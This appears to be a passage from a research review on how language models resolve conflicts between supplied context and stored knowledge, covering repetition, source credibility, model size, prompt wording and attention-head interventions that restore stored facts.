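The documents vary widely in quality, and the labelling models rated three-quarters of them weak. One document, printed as an example of evidence that diamond mining does not help local economies, is just a bibliographic reference to an article about mining and rice farming in Liberia. Ten paraphrases of a strong page will all be strong, whereas ten distinct pages will usually include a few like that reference. If the pages chosen for paraphrasing were better than average, this difference in quality alone would favour the paraphrases.

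The number of documents also differs. Each question has fewer than five pages per side on average, while a model can write any number of paraphrases, so some of the paraphrases' late lead may come from their greater number. With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be 4 to 5 points if the rates were independent. The gaps of 6 and 7 points in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are therefore weak evidence individually, though the difference has the same direction in all four models.

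The flip rates also provide little evidence about whether context overrides stored knowledge. Most of the questions have no settled answer for a model to know, and when Naphade asked for probabilities, the instructions were to use only the information provided. A model that changed its answer after reading several pages arguing one side was largely following the prompt.

### Evidence on both sides

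Paraphrases lost much of their advantage when the model had already seen an opposing page. In this version, Naphade started with one page on each side and then added pages to one side. Models changed their answers much less often, and needed more documents when they did. In Llama-3.1-70B, extra paraphrases soon had little further effect, while extra distinct pages kept more of theirs, which is the pattern the benchmark requires. In the smaller models, paraphrases still had more effect than distinct pages in some cases.

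The order of the pages had a modest effect. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the page supporting that answer came first. When asked, the models detected the disagreement about 90% of the time and matched pages to the correct side about 76% of the time.

However, a model that detects a disagreement may not become less sure of its answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* examined question-answering models that could draw on up to 100 retrieved passages. In their best-performing settings, these models relied mostly on the passages, yet contradictions between passages hardly changed their confidence. Conflicting evidence should have made them less certain. The researchers proposed a form of calibration that discourages a model from giving a single answer when passages conflict.

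Naphade also reports that larger models move less. Across ten Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the average change in the probability of "yes" followed the curve

$$y = 0.180\,x^{-0.097},$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. This is a gentle slope, from 0.18 at 1 billion parameters to about 0.12 at 70 billion, and the fit explains less than half of the variation between models.

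The paper also reports an average shift ten times as large for DeepSeek-R1-8B as for Llama-3.1-70B (0.075 against 0.0074), but this difference is probably an artefact of averaging. The two figures nearly match the change in each model's average probability of "yes", in which shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-70B also changed its answer on 12% of all the questions when it saw the full set of documents, which would be unlikely if its typical shift were less than one percentage point.

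### Two accounts or two tables

*Whose Facts Win?* separates the number of sources from the number of times a claim appears. Its facts concern fictional people, places and products, so the models have no stored answer. Each prompt contains two tables that disagree about one value, such as a date of birth, and the model chooses between answers A and B. The researchers built 7,440 such pairs and measured how far the choice moved when they attached a source to each table:

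$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources}).$$

The subtraction removes any preference the model has for one of the values regardless of source. A positive score means that table A gets more support from its source than table B gets from its own.

The 13 models, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, had 3 to 72 billion parameters. All of them preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media accounts. Overall, government ranked first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

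The researchers then set one government table against two agreeing social media reports, which they presented in three ways.

| Social media side | Average shift caused by the addition |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts, named together above a single table | 6.2 points |

Whenever the table appeared twice, all 13 models came to prefer the social media answer. When two accounts shared one table, the models mostly still preferred the government's answer.

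A second copy of the same table from the same account moved the models by 30 points, and attributing that copy to a different account added only about 4 more. A model that followed the majority would have ignored a repeat from the same account, and would have responded to two accounts about equally in both layouts. The researchers conclude that the models were responding to repeated tokens rather than to the number of sources. The effect of repetition was even stronger when neither side had a source, so source credibility weakened it somewhat.

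Another possible explanation is that repeating a table also adds an item to the prompt. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, changed the number of items without repeating any words. They presented four 40-word extracts from one document on a contested question as either one record or four, with the same text in the same order. Splitting the extracts into four records moved four small open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B) 10 to 33 points towards the side the extracts supported. Merging extracts from four different documents into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

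The effect kept its direction when both versions had the same number of slots, headers and token count. In seven of eight comparisons, splitting 160 words into four records also had a larger effect than expanding a single record from 40 words to 160. In a further test on invented products, however, the direction of the effect depended on the model.

The models in *Whose Facts Win?* may therefore have responded to the number of tables as well as to the repeated words. Neither reliably indicates how many people have independently reported something. The experiment also required the models to answer immediately with a single letter, without reasoning first. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually chose one of the two values, although nothing in the tables showed which was correct.

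### Training a model to discount repetition

The simplest remedy tested was an instruction to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, ending "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." In the Qwen2.5 models, this weakened the effect of repetition more when one account was repeated than when two accounts agreed, which is sensible. In most cases, however, the instruction did not restore the models' original ranking of sources.

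Fine-tuning worked better. The method uses two versions of one model: a teacher $f_t$, which stays fixed, and a student $f_s$, which the training adjusts. Let $U$ be a prompt that shows each table once and $R$ the same prompt with one table repeated. The training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

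$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term keeps the student's answers close to the teacher's on ordinary prompts. The second, which has four-fifths of the weight, trains the student to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher would answer it without the repetition.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 pairs of tables about 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and individuals as the sources. They then trained it for 200 more steps with the first term alone, to preserve its source preferences. They tested it on 361 other entities, with two kinds of source absent from training (governments and social media accounts), and prompted it to consider credibility.

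Repeating an unsourced table shifted the model's preference away from a government table by 45.9 points before training and 9.55 points after. When nothing was repeated, the model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government table after training. In comparisons between the government and social media accounts, training reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 and slightly increased the preference for the government.

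These figures combine the effects of the training and the credibility prompt, and they come from one small model choosing between tables. The method could also overcorrect, because it brought the model's response to two accounts with separate tables closer to its response to two accounts sharing one table. This helps if one account copied the other, but it discards real evidence if each checked the fact separately.

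### Repeating a passage that nothing contradicts

Repetition had very little effect when the prompt contained only one answer. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,900 questions about invented events, which the models could almost never answer without documents. They supplied up to five documents supporting the correct answer. These were exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or documents from different genres, such as news reports, blogs and encyclopaedia articles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

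| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres | One encyclopaedia article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 | 84.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 | 82.4 |

(The last column comes from a different selection of 551 questions.)

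Ross and colleagues attribute the large gain in the fifth column to the diversity of the documents, but much of it may come from the encyclopaedia article that every five-genre set includes. Such an article on its own did almost as well as the full set, or slightly better in Gemma 3 12B. The researchers did find that the gain persisted in Llama 3.1 8B on 252 questions for which no document contained the wording of the answer. The gain on those questions therefore can't come from an added document containing that wording, but an encyclopaedia article could still be easier for a model to use for other reasons.

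A single paraphrase was also less useful than the original document, by 2 to 6 points. If paraphrasing also weakens documents on contested questions, that would help explain why distinct pages did better in GroupQA when the model saw only one or two.

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) obtained a similar result with real facts. They gave models five retrieved passages for questions that require several pieces of information, then duplicated one passage, usually one the model had already used. Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5% of 200 questions correctly both with and without the duplicate. GPT-5.2 went from 69% to 67% on 100 questions, a difference well within sampling error. Removing the passage instead cut Qwen-3 8B's accuracy to 28.5%, so the passage did affect its answers. Ross and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that verbatim duplicates leave overall correctness unchanged but alter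 which passages the model credits.

The duplicate still slightly changed which passages Qwen-3 8B reported using, and in one example it lowered the model's stated confidence in a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.5.

These results are compatible with the large effects in *Whose Facts Win?*. Repeating a passage can change which of two competing answers a model gives, but it adds nothing new when only one answer is available. A false claim that contradicts stored knowledge also competes with another answer, so the experiments with conflicting tables are probably the better guide to the effect of repeating one, although their models had no stored answer. Neither retrieval study duplicated a false passage.

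### Separate observations

Some recent models distinguish repetition from independent evidence quite well when the prompt states where each report came from. Zhang and colleagues tested this with invented scenarios. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2.0 percentage points, and having a second person pass on the same report changed them by 5.7 points. Replacing the passed-on report with the second person's own separate observation changed them by 58.7 points. The same replacement changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3.

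The benchmark requires this ordering, and it differs sharply from how the older models chose between tables. The newer models may be better at this, but the scenarios also state who observed what, which the tables did not. Even so, a model's response to independence can vary. In another set of scenarios, where the sources' past records and the quality of their evidence also varied, independence changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7.

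Real documents seldom state their origins so plainly. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a failure in an AI search system in which several documents repeated one false claim and so seemed to corroborate each other. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that three AI agents that share a model family or a search corpus may supply much less independent information than three unrelated agents would. It also reports that a model adopts a source's error more often when the error matches a wrong answer the model already found plausible.

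Shao and colleagues found that instructing a good model to count each source only once can make it worse. They told four models how the reports in their invented worlds were generated, including the degree of dependence, and asked for the probability that the hidden state was 1. They then asked again with an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. They scored each model by the mean squared difference between its probability and the exact one.

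When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instructed rule almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and their error rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical miss of about 21 percentage points. The rule produces almost exactly that much error on its own, so their unaided answers must have been very nearly correct. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule closely in only 165 cases, but its error fell by 0.014.

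Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent and better when they were effectively copies, where the instruction reduced its error by 0.030. Without the instruction, its error on copies was therefore at least as large as if it had counted every copy as a new report.

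## How firmly the model holds the fact and what it is asked to do

Detail, evidence and repetition can change only the answers that a bare claim has not already changed. In tests by Li and colleagues, two paraphrases raised GPT-4's acceptance of a false sentence by 39 percentage points on Natural Questions, from 48%, but by only about 13 on PopQA, from 85%. The rise was smaller on PopQA because GPT-4 had few answers left to change. Measured in log-odds, the effect was slightly larger there, at roughly 2.4 compared with 2.0.

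The same added text can therefore seem to have a large or negligible effect, depending on how often the model already follows the context. Text that raises the log-odds of the false answer by 2 raises that rate from 6% to 32%, from 50% to 88%, or from 99% to 99.9%. The starting rate depends largely on how firmly the model holds the fact and on what the prompt asks it to do.

### One sentence is often enough

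Jeripity Venkata measured this starting rate in five models. The 450 questions came from PopQA, and each false answer was a random name of the right kind, so one prompt named John Farrow as the director of the TV series *Breaking Bad*. The false sentence appeared in three settings: alone before the question, after a reminder of the model's earlier answer that began "You said", and in the second turn of a conversation that already contained the model's reply. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

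| Model | Sentence alone | After "You said" | After the model's own reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

In the first three models, elaborating the single sentence could have added at most 0.9 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. The possible gain was large only for Llama 4 Maverick, at about 15 points overall and 28 on the best-known third of the facts.

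Many of these false answers did not replace a correct one, since even GPT-5.5 knew only 62% of the facts. However, the paper splits the "You said" results by whether the model had originally been right. On questions they had answered correctly, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer after one unsupported sentence 98% of the time, Gemini 96%, Claude 93%, DeepSeek 78% and Llama 57%. Only Llama adopted the false answer significantly less often when it had been right than when it had been wrong (83%).

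### When the model has already answered

Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about 14 points less often when their own reply was in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the models treating "You said" as another claim from the user, whereas a reply in their own turn makes their stored knowledge compete with the text. But the two-turn prompt also announced that a new source disagreed, which could itself have made the models less likely to follow the false sentence. DeepSeek's large drop is partly due to scoring, since about a quarter of its replies contained neither answer. Without those replies, its rate would be about 72%.

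Seeing its earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change it, for reasons unrelated to how well the model knows the fact. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from an invented second model, stated that model's supposed accuracy, and asked for a final choice. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

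The questions and the stored knowledge were the same in both halves, so the difference came from whether the model could see its earlier answer. When that answer was visible and the advice was blank or in agreement, Gemma never changed it. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview showed the same bias. GPT-5.5's drop from 98% to 84% may therefore reflect a tendency to stick with earlier answers as much as a firm hold on the facts.

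Kumaran and colleagues also compared the models with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the only alternative. The model's confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%,$$

so it should keep its answer. In practice, the models gave opposing advice much more weight than agreeing advice, even though the theorem treats the two symmetrically. The same model can thus be too attached to an answer it can see and too easily moved by disagreement.

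### Well-known facts

Once the model's own reply was in the conversation, well-known facts resisted more. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into thirds by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Between the least-known and best-known thirds, the context-following rate fell from 95% to 72% in Claude, from 95% to 71% in GPT-5.5, from 85% to 54% in Llama and from 64% to 43% in DeepSeek. Gemini's hardly moved. (The paper's discussion of safety gives GPT-5.5's 94.6% as its rate for well-known facts, but the results show that it belongs to the obscure ones.)

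A regression expresses the same trend without dividing the questions into thirds. For a page with $v$ monthly views and a model that follows the false sentence with probability $P$, it fits

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = a + \beta \log(v+1).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ was between −0.38 and −0.50 in all five models, so each was less likely to follow the false text on subjects with more page views. Claude's coefficient was −0.39, which means that each unit on the logarithmic scale, or about 2.7 times as many page views, multiplies the odds of following the text by $e^{-0.39}$, or 0.68. Ten times as many views multiplies them by 0.41. If Claude follows the false text 95% of the time on an obscure subject (odds of 19 to 1), it would follow it about 89% of the time on a subject with ten times the views, and still about 76% of the time on one with a hundred times the views.

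Few of these facts are as well known as the capital of Poland. Pages in the lowest third had between 27 and 373 views a month, and those in the top third had at least 2,893.

Another problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that the program drew the false answers at random, so some were absurd. One sentence made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, the father of the American politician Rand Paul. John Farrow, another false answer, died decades before *Breaking Bad* began. A model that knows roughly who Rand Paul is can reject the Assyrian king without remembering the name of Paul's father, and it is more likely to know such things about famous subjects. Part of the effect of fame may therefore come from how easily the model can spot an absurd answer.

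To check this, Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone sentence. The link between fame and resistance became less than half as strong but remained significant. This is a harsh test because Llama had answered most of the 60 correctly without help, so removing them also removes much of its genuine knowledge.

The number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, made no difference once the regression included page views. But this number includes edits to every part of the entry, so it is a poor measure of whether the particular fact was in dispute.

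Fouilhé and colleagues tested the effect of fame using world capitals, measuring fame by how often each country's name appears in ordinary text. In 17 of their 31 models, there was a clear trend: the more often a country was mentioned, the more often the model gave the capital it had stored rather than the false one in the prompt. Pythia-12B gave the stored capital 11% of the time for the rarest tenth of countries and 75% for the most common tenth. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such trend. The researchers suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare capitals securely, or that word frequency in ordinary text may be a poor guide to those models' training data.

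A simpler possible explanation for Qwen3-14B's result is that it gave the stored capital less than 3% of the time in every group of countries, which left almost no room to detect an effect of fame. Qwen3-32B gave it between 9% and 16% of the time, which left a little more room.

### Prior probability and distance from the truth

Page views and word counts stand in for something that experimenters can sometimes measure directly, the probability a model gives its answer before it reads the text. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, built two scores on this idea. The persuasion score of a context $c$ for a question $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers with and without the context:

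$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid c, q)\, \log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}.$$

The susceptibility score of a question is the average of this over many contexts:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_{c} p(c)\, \psi(c, q).$$

A susceptibility of zero means that no context changes the probabilities at all.

They applied the scores to six Pythia models, with questions on 122 topics about both real and invented people, places and things. In Pythia-6.9B, questions about real ones were significantly less susceptible than questions about invented ones on 73 topics when the questions were open and on 61 when they were yes-or-no. Susceptibility also fell as the subject and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but only weakly (correlation −0.23). A clearer pattern was that very familiar subjects never had the highest scores, while unfamiliar ones could have high or low scores. Adding "definitely"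 to the context helped mainly on yes-or-no questions, where it may simply have made the word "yes" more likely.

The persuasion score measures the size of a change but not its direction. If a model is evenly split between Warsaw and London, a text that makes it 90% sure of London scores about 0.37, and so does a text that makes it 90% sure of Warsaw. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a score that measures movement toward a chosen target answer. In its simplest form, the score is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without the context, so with London as the target, the two texts score 0.4 and −0.4. When they tested 500 false statements about official languages on Qwen2.5-7B, some had high scores even though the model's final answer did not match the text, so a count of changed answers would have missed their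 effect.

*ClashEval*, by Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), tested six models on 1,294 questions, each paired with a document in which the researchers had altered the answer. They multiplied numbers by between 0.1 and 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names with slight, significant or comical variants. On questions a model had answered correctly without a document, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Both models are long out of date, so the relationships are now more interesting than the rates.

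The models followed the document less often as the false value moved further from the truth. Asked for a tennis player's doubles partner, GPT-4o accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of Sandy Gumulya but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya". The models also followed the document less often when they had been more confident in their original answer before seeing it. The slopes for different subjects ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the original answer lowered the context-following rate by between 1 and 4.5 points. Even at the steepest slope, a fully confident model would be only 45 points less likely to follow the document than one with no confidence.

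Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge. GPT-4o's average probability for its answers about drug doses was 82%, but only 58% of those answers were correct. Wu and colleagues still used these probabilities to choose between the model's answers with and without a document. They ranked each answer's probability among other answers produced under the same condition, then kept whichever answer ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it kept a wrong answer despite a correct document about four times as often.

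### Size and further training

Larger models tended to keep their stored answers more often. Across the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between size and the share of stored answers was 0.53 overall and about 0.8 for athletes, authors and company founders. Much of the correlation for authors and founders must come from the small models never having learned the facts. For capitals, which all but the smallest models knew well, the correlation was 0.48. The effect of size also differed between model families, and it was almost absent for capitals in the instruction-trained Qwen3 models.

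Du and colleagues (2026) found similar results with a stricter test in their study of how a claim's wording affects models. They counted only facts that each model knew, so missing knowledge can't explain the pattern. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed false statements less often than smaller ones, but the instruction-trained Qwen3 models followed them at a high rate at every size. Naphade also found that larger models shifted less on average on contested questions.

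Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, did not consistently raise or lower the share of stored answers in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues. The table shows the change from the base models in percentage points.

| Kind of fact | Qwen3 | Ministral-3, instruction-trained | Ministral-3, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
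| Book authors | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All six kinds | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

Individual models can differ even more than these averages suggest. On book authors, post-training lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 60 points and raised that of the instruction-trained Ministral-3 of the same size by 62. The models read raw text without their usual chat format, which could distort the comparison. But Qwen3-8B was also unusual in the 2026 study by Du and colleagues, where it followed false statements 18 points more than its base version did. Most instruction-trained models in that study followed them no more than their base versions. A model's training may therefore matter as much as its parameter count.

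### The wording of the question

Changing a few words of the question could outweigh all of this. Fouilhé and colleagues put the same false sentence about a capital before five different endings, with no filler. Qwen3-14B gave the stored capital 0% of the time when the prompt ended in a question followed by "A:", 71% when it ended "The capital of Poland is", and 95% when it ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-32B went from 2% with the first of these endings to 95% with the last. Depending on the wording tested, both models could seem to have little or no resistance to false context or to be almost immune to it.

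The finding that fame made no difference to these two models also comes from the question-and-answer form, so it may not hold for other wordings. The wording changed the rate by only 7 to 16 points in GPT-2, but in Pythia the effect grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest. A plausible reason is that larger models have a stored answer that the wording can bring out.

Explicit instructions also affect how closely a model follows a document. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4 followed the document less when prompted to use its reasonable judgment than when prompted to adhere to it strictly. The reasonable-judgment prompt also made the model's prior confidence matter more.

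### Obeying a text and believing it

In the clearest test of instructions, Jeripity Venkata left the false sentence in the prompt and told the models to use their own knowledge. This lowered the rate to between 6% in GPT-5.5 and 71% in DeepSeek V3. Under this instruction too, the rate fell with fame. From the least-known to the best-known third, it dropped from 12% to 0% in Claude, from 56% to 27% in Llama and from 77% to 39% in DeepSeek.

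The low rates in GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini show that the false sentence did not erase the models' stored answers, since an instruction could bring them back. The rates also suggest that these models followed the lone sentence so often because they interpreted the prompt as a request for the answer in the text. Gemini is the best example, because it followed the text 96% of the time even after stating its own answer, but only 12% of the time when told not to rely on the text.

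This does not show that the models disbelieved the text, because the instruction also warned that the document might contain errors. Even a model that had believed the document might well doubt it after such a warning and change its answer. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the instruction that made prompted models abandon false facts went further, telling the model that it had learned something false. Neither test distinguishes between the effects of "answer from your own knowledge" and "this text is unreliable". A cleaner test would vary the two independently.

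The overall rates match the breakdown by fame only if they exclude replies that contained neither answer. If so, the false answer appeared in 5 or 6 of the 100 replies from each of GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, but 18, 34 and 49 replies respectively contained neither the false answer nor the expected one. Some of these may have been refusals, mistakes or names the scoring program failed to match. With the instruction, the models rarely gave the false answer, but they gave the stored answer less often than the overall rates suggest.

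Evidence from models' internal states suggests that they may do more than play along with false context. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B false statements about facts they knew and let them reason before answering. They then copied each model's internal states into a separate run with a neutral prompt and checked which answer the resulting text named. Their score is positive when the true answer dominates and negative when the false one does. Telling Gemma to treat the user as authoritative, instead of trusting its own knowledge, lowered the score from −0.01 to −0.49. The same change lowered Llama's score from 0.26 to 0.12.

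The instruction therefore affected the reasoning as well as the final word. When the researchers artificially strengthened the answer a model had not chosen, its final preference usually shifted towards that answer. These internal states therefore influence what the model says, which is why Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call them beliefs. But an idea can guide what someone writes without being a belief, as when a novelist makes London the capital of Poland in a story. Even a neutral mention of the false answer, such as "Ankara is a city" before a question about Afghanistan's capital, lowered the scores somewhat. The measure tracks the answer the model is working with, which may not be the one it would give as true.

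The distinction makes little practical difference to someone who asks a plain question and gets a false answer. It matters more for predicting when length and detail will have an effect. An instruction to use stored knowledge lowers the starting rate in the stronger models to around 10%, so a more persuasive text could still raise it a lot. *Task Matters* suggests that such a text can raise it, since plausible contradictions sharply lowered GPT-5.2's score even under an instruction of this kind. But those passages differed from Jeripity Venkata's sentences in more than length, and some of them were not false. Neither study tested a model with both a bare sentence and a developed passage about the same well-known fact under this instruction, where any effect of elaboration could be largest.

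## How the network settles between stored and supplied answers

Researchers read and alter the internal states of models with public weights to find out whether false text erases a stored fact, outweighs it, or changes which source the model uses. A model's answers alone can't show which of these happens.

These models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token of the prompt, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens: each head gives the tokens weights that sum to 1 and reads most from those with the largest weights. A feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately, and much of the model's stored knowledge seems to lie there. If $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ entering layer $l$, then

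$$\tilde{h}_i^l = h_i^l + \text{Attn}^l(h_{1:i}^l), \qquad h_i^{l+1} = \tilde{h}_i^l + \text{FF}^l(\tilde{h}_i^l).$$

After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary. A closer match gives that token a higher score, called a logit, and so a higher probability.

### Two routes to the next word

In the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", one route to an answer starts from the word "Poland". Middle feed-forward layers process this subject, and later layers carry the resulting fact to the end of the prompt. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) builds on an earlier description of this process as passing an argument (here, Poland) and then applying a function (here, "capital of").

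Recall combines the output of several attention heads. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some heads read mainly from the subject, others mainly from the relation, and a third kind from both. When the question is the capital of Poland, the first kind roughly promotes things associated with Poland and the second promotes capitals. Each kind also supports some wrong answers, but Warsaw gets the most support in total.

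The second route is copying, in which induction heads promote London because it followed "capital of Poland is" earlier in the prompt.

Because the components' contributions add up, the competition has a simple approximate form:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{London})}{P(\text{Warsaw})} \approx \sum_k o_k \cdot (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}).$$

Here $o_k$ is what component $k$ adds at the final token, after the model's last rescaling step, and the $u$ vectors are the fixed vectors for the two answers. The model can therefore answer "London" because copying adds a lot or because recall adds little, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

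### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues used this sum to score all 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B, looking for memory heads, which favour the stored capital, and context heads, which favour the capital in the prompt. They then scaled the output of one head at a time and observed how the answers changed.

Changing a memory head in layer 15 had the strongest effect. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the context from 26% to 86.2%, and cut the share of stored answers from 43% to 4%. It also removed the effect of a country's fame on the answers, which suggests that fame affects answers through recall. When the researchers strengthened a context head instead, the effect of fame remained.

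A negative factor makes a head subtract what it would have added, which is a stronger change than silencing it. The experiment therefore shows that this head can determine the answer, but it overstates how much the answer normally depends on the head. Pushing the model toward stored answers was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised their share only to 50%, perhaps because the feed-forward layers hold much of the knowledge.

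The label "memory head" is also too broad, because the head mostly promotes geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same settings to CounterFact, a set of facts about products, people and other subjects, stored and supplied answers both became less common and invalid replies increased.

### Heads that change roles

Li and colleagues, in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when a coherent paragraph replaces the one-sentence falsehood. In Gemma-2b, they identified the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false capital after a single sentence, by 11 to 18 percentage points. After a paragraph, removing two of these heads lowered that probability by 13 and 17 points, and raised the probability of the stored capital by 7 and 9. (The paper calls the four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the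 false answer is by the usual definition a memory head.)

A head's effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so changing one head can alter what later heads do. After a false paragraph, the probability of the stored capital was 3%. Removing the best single head raised it to 12%, and removing the best three together raised it to 24%, but removing the best ten raised it only to 14%.

Li and colleagues also removed whole layers or parts of layers. Nearly every removal made the correct answer less likely when the prompt contained no falsehood, and more likely after a false paragraph. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because an answer with a probability of 3% cannot fall much further and almost any disruption could raise it.

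Their intervention, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), is designed to avoid these interactions:

1. Test every head on four examples, and keep about five whose adjustment helps, or at least does no harm, under every type of conflict.
2. Run the model normally and save those heads' outputs.
3. Run it again, adding scaled copies of the saved outputs.

The saved outputs come from an undisturbed run, so a change to an early head can't distort the correction at a later one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

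| Model and prompt | No change | Told to use its memory | Heads adjusted in one run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, no false text | 78.1 | 78.1 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| Gemma-2b, false sentence | 11.3 | 29.6 | 59.4 | 75.3 |
| Gemma-2b, false paragraph | 0.2 | 10.5 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama2-7B, no false text | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Llama2-7B, false sentence | 25.9 | 55.0 | 74.4 | 82.5 |
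| Llama2-7B, false paragraph | 0.2 | 19.8 | 71.1 | 83.0 |

The two models almost never gave the correct answer after a false paragraph, yet JuICE restored nearly all the accuracy they had without one. The researchers selected the heads using only capital cities, so the adjustment can't have supplied the names of authors or company founders, and the network must still have been able to retrieve them.

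Li and colleagues also show how one head could come to do both jobs. They analyse a tiny two-layer transformer that learns to recall facts and to copy words that followed an earlier trigger. Given a prompt that calls for both, it recalls the fact when

$$e^{a_{\text{copy}}}\, w_{\text{copy}} < e^{a_{\text{recall}}}\, w_{\text{recall}}.$$

The $a$ terms determine how much attention the second layer gives to the word it could copy and to the subject, and the $w$ terms determine how strongly it turns each into an answer. The $a$ terms are exponentiated, so if $a_{\text{copy}}$ is larger by 1, the stored association must be about 2.7 times as strong as the copying for the network to give the stored answer. This may help explain why small changes of wording can reverse an answer, though a real model has many heads and layers.

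### When the two answers separate

Fouilhé and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to see where in the network one answer pulls ahead. It applies the model's final decoding step to the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last. For 500 prompts about capitals in each condition, they measured the gap

$$\Delta_\ell = \log P_\ell(\text{false capital}) - \log P_\ell(\text{stored capital}).$$

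In every model family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. *Simulated Adoption* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. When a false context changed a correct answer, the correct answer's logit fell most sharply in the last fifth of the layers.

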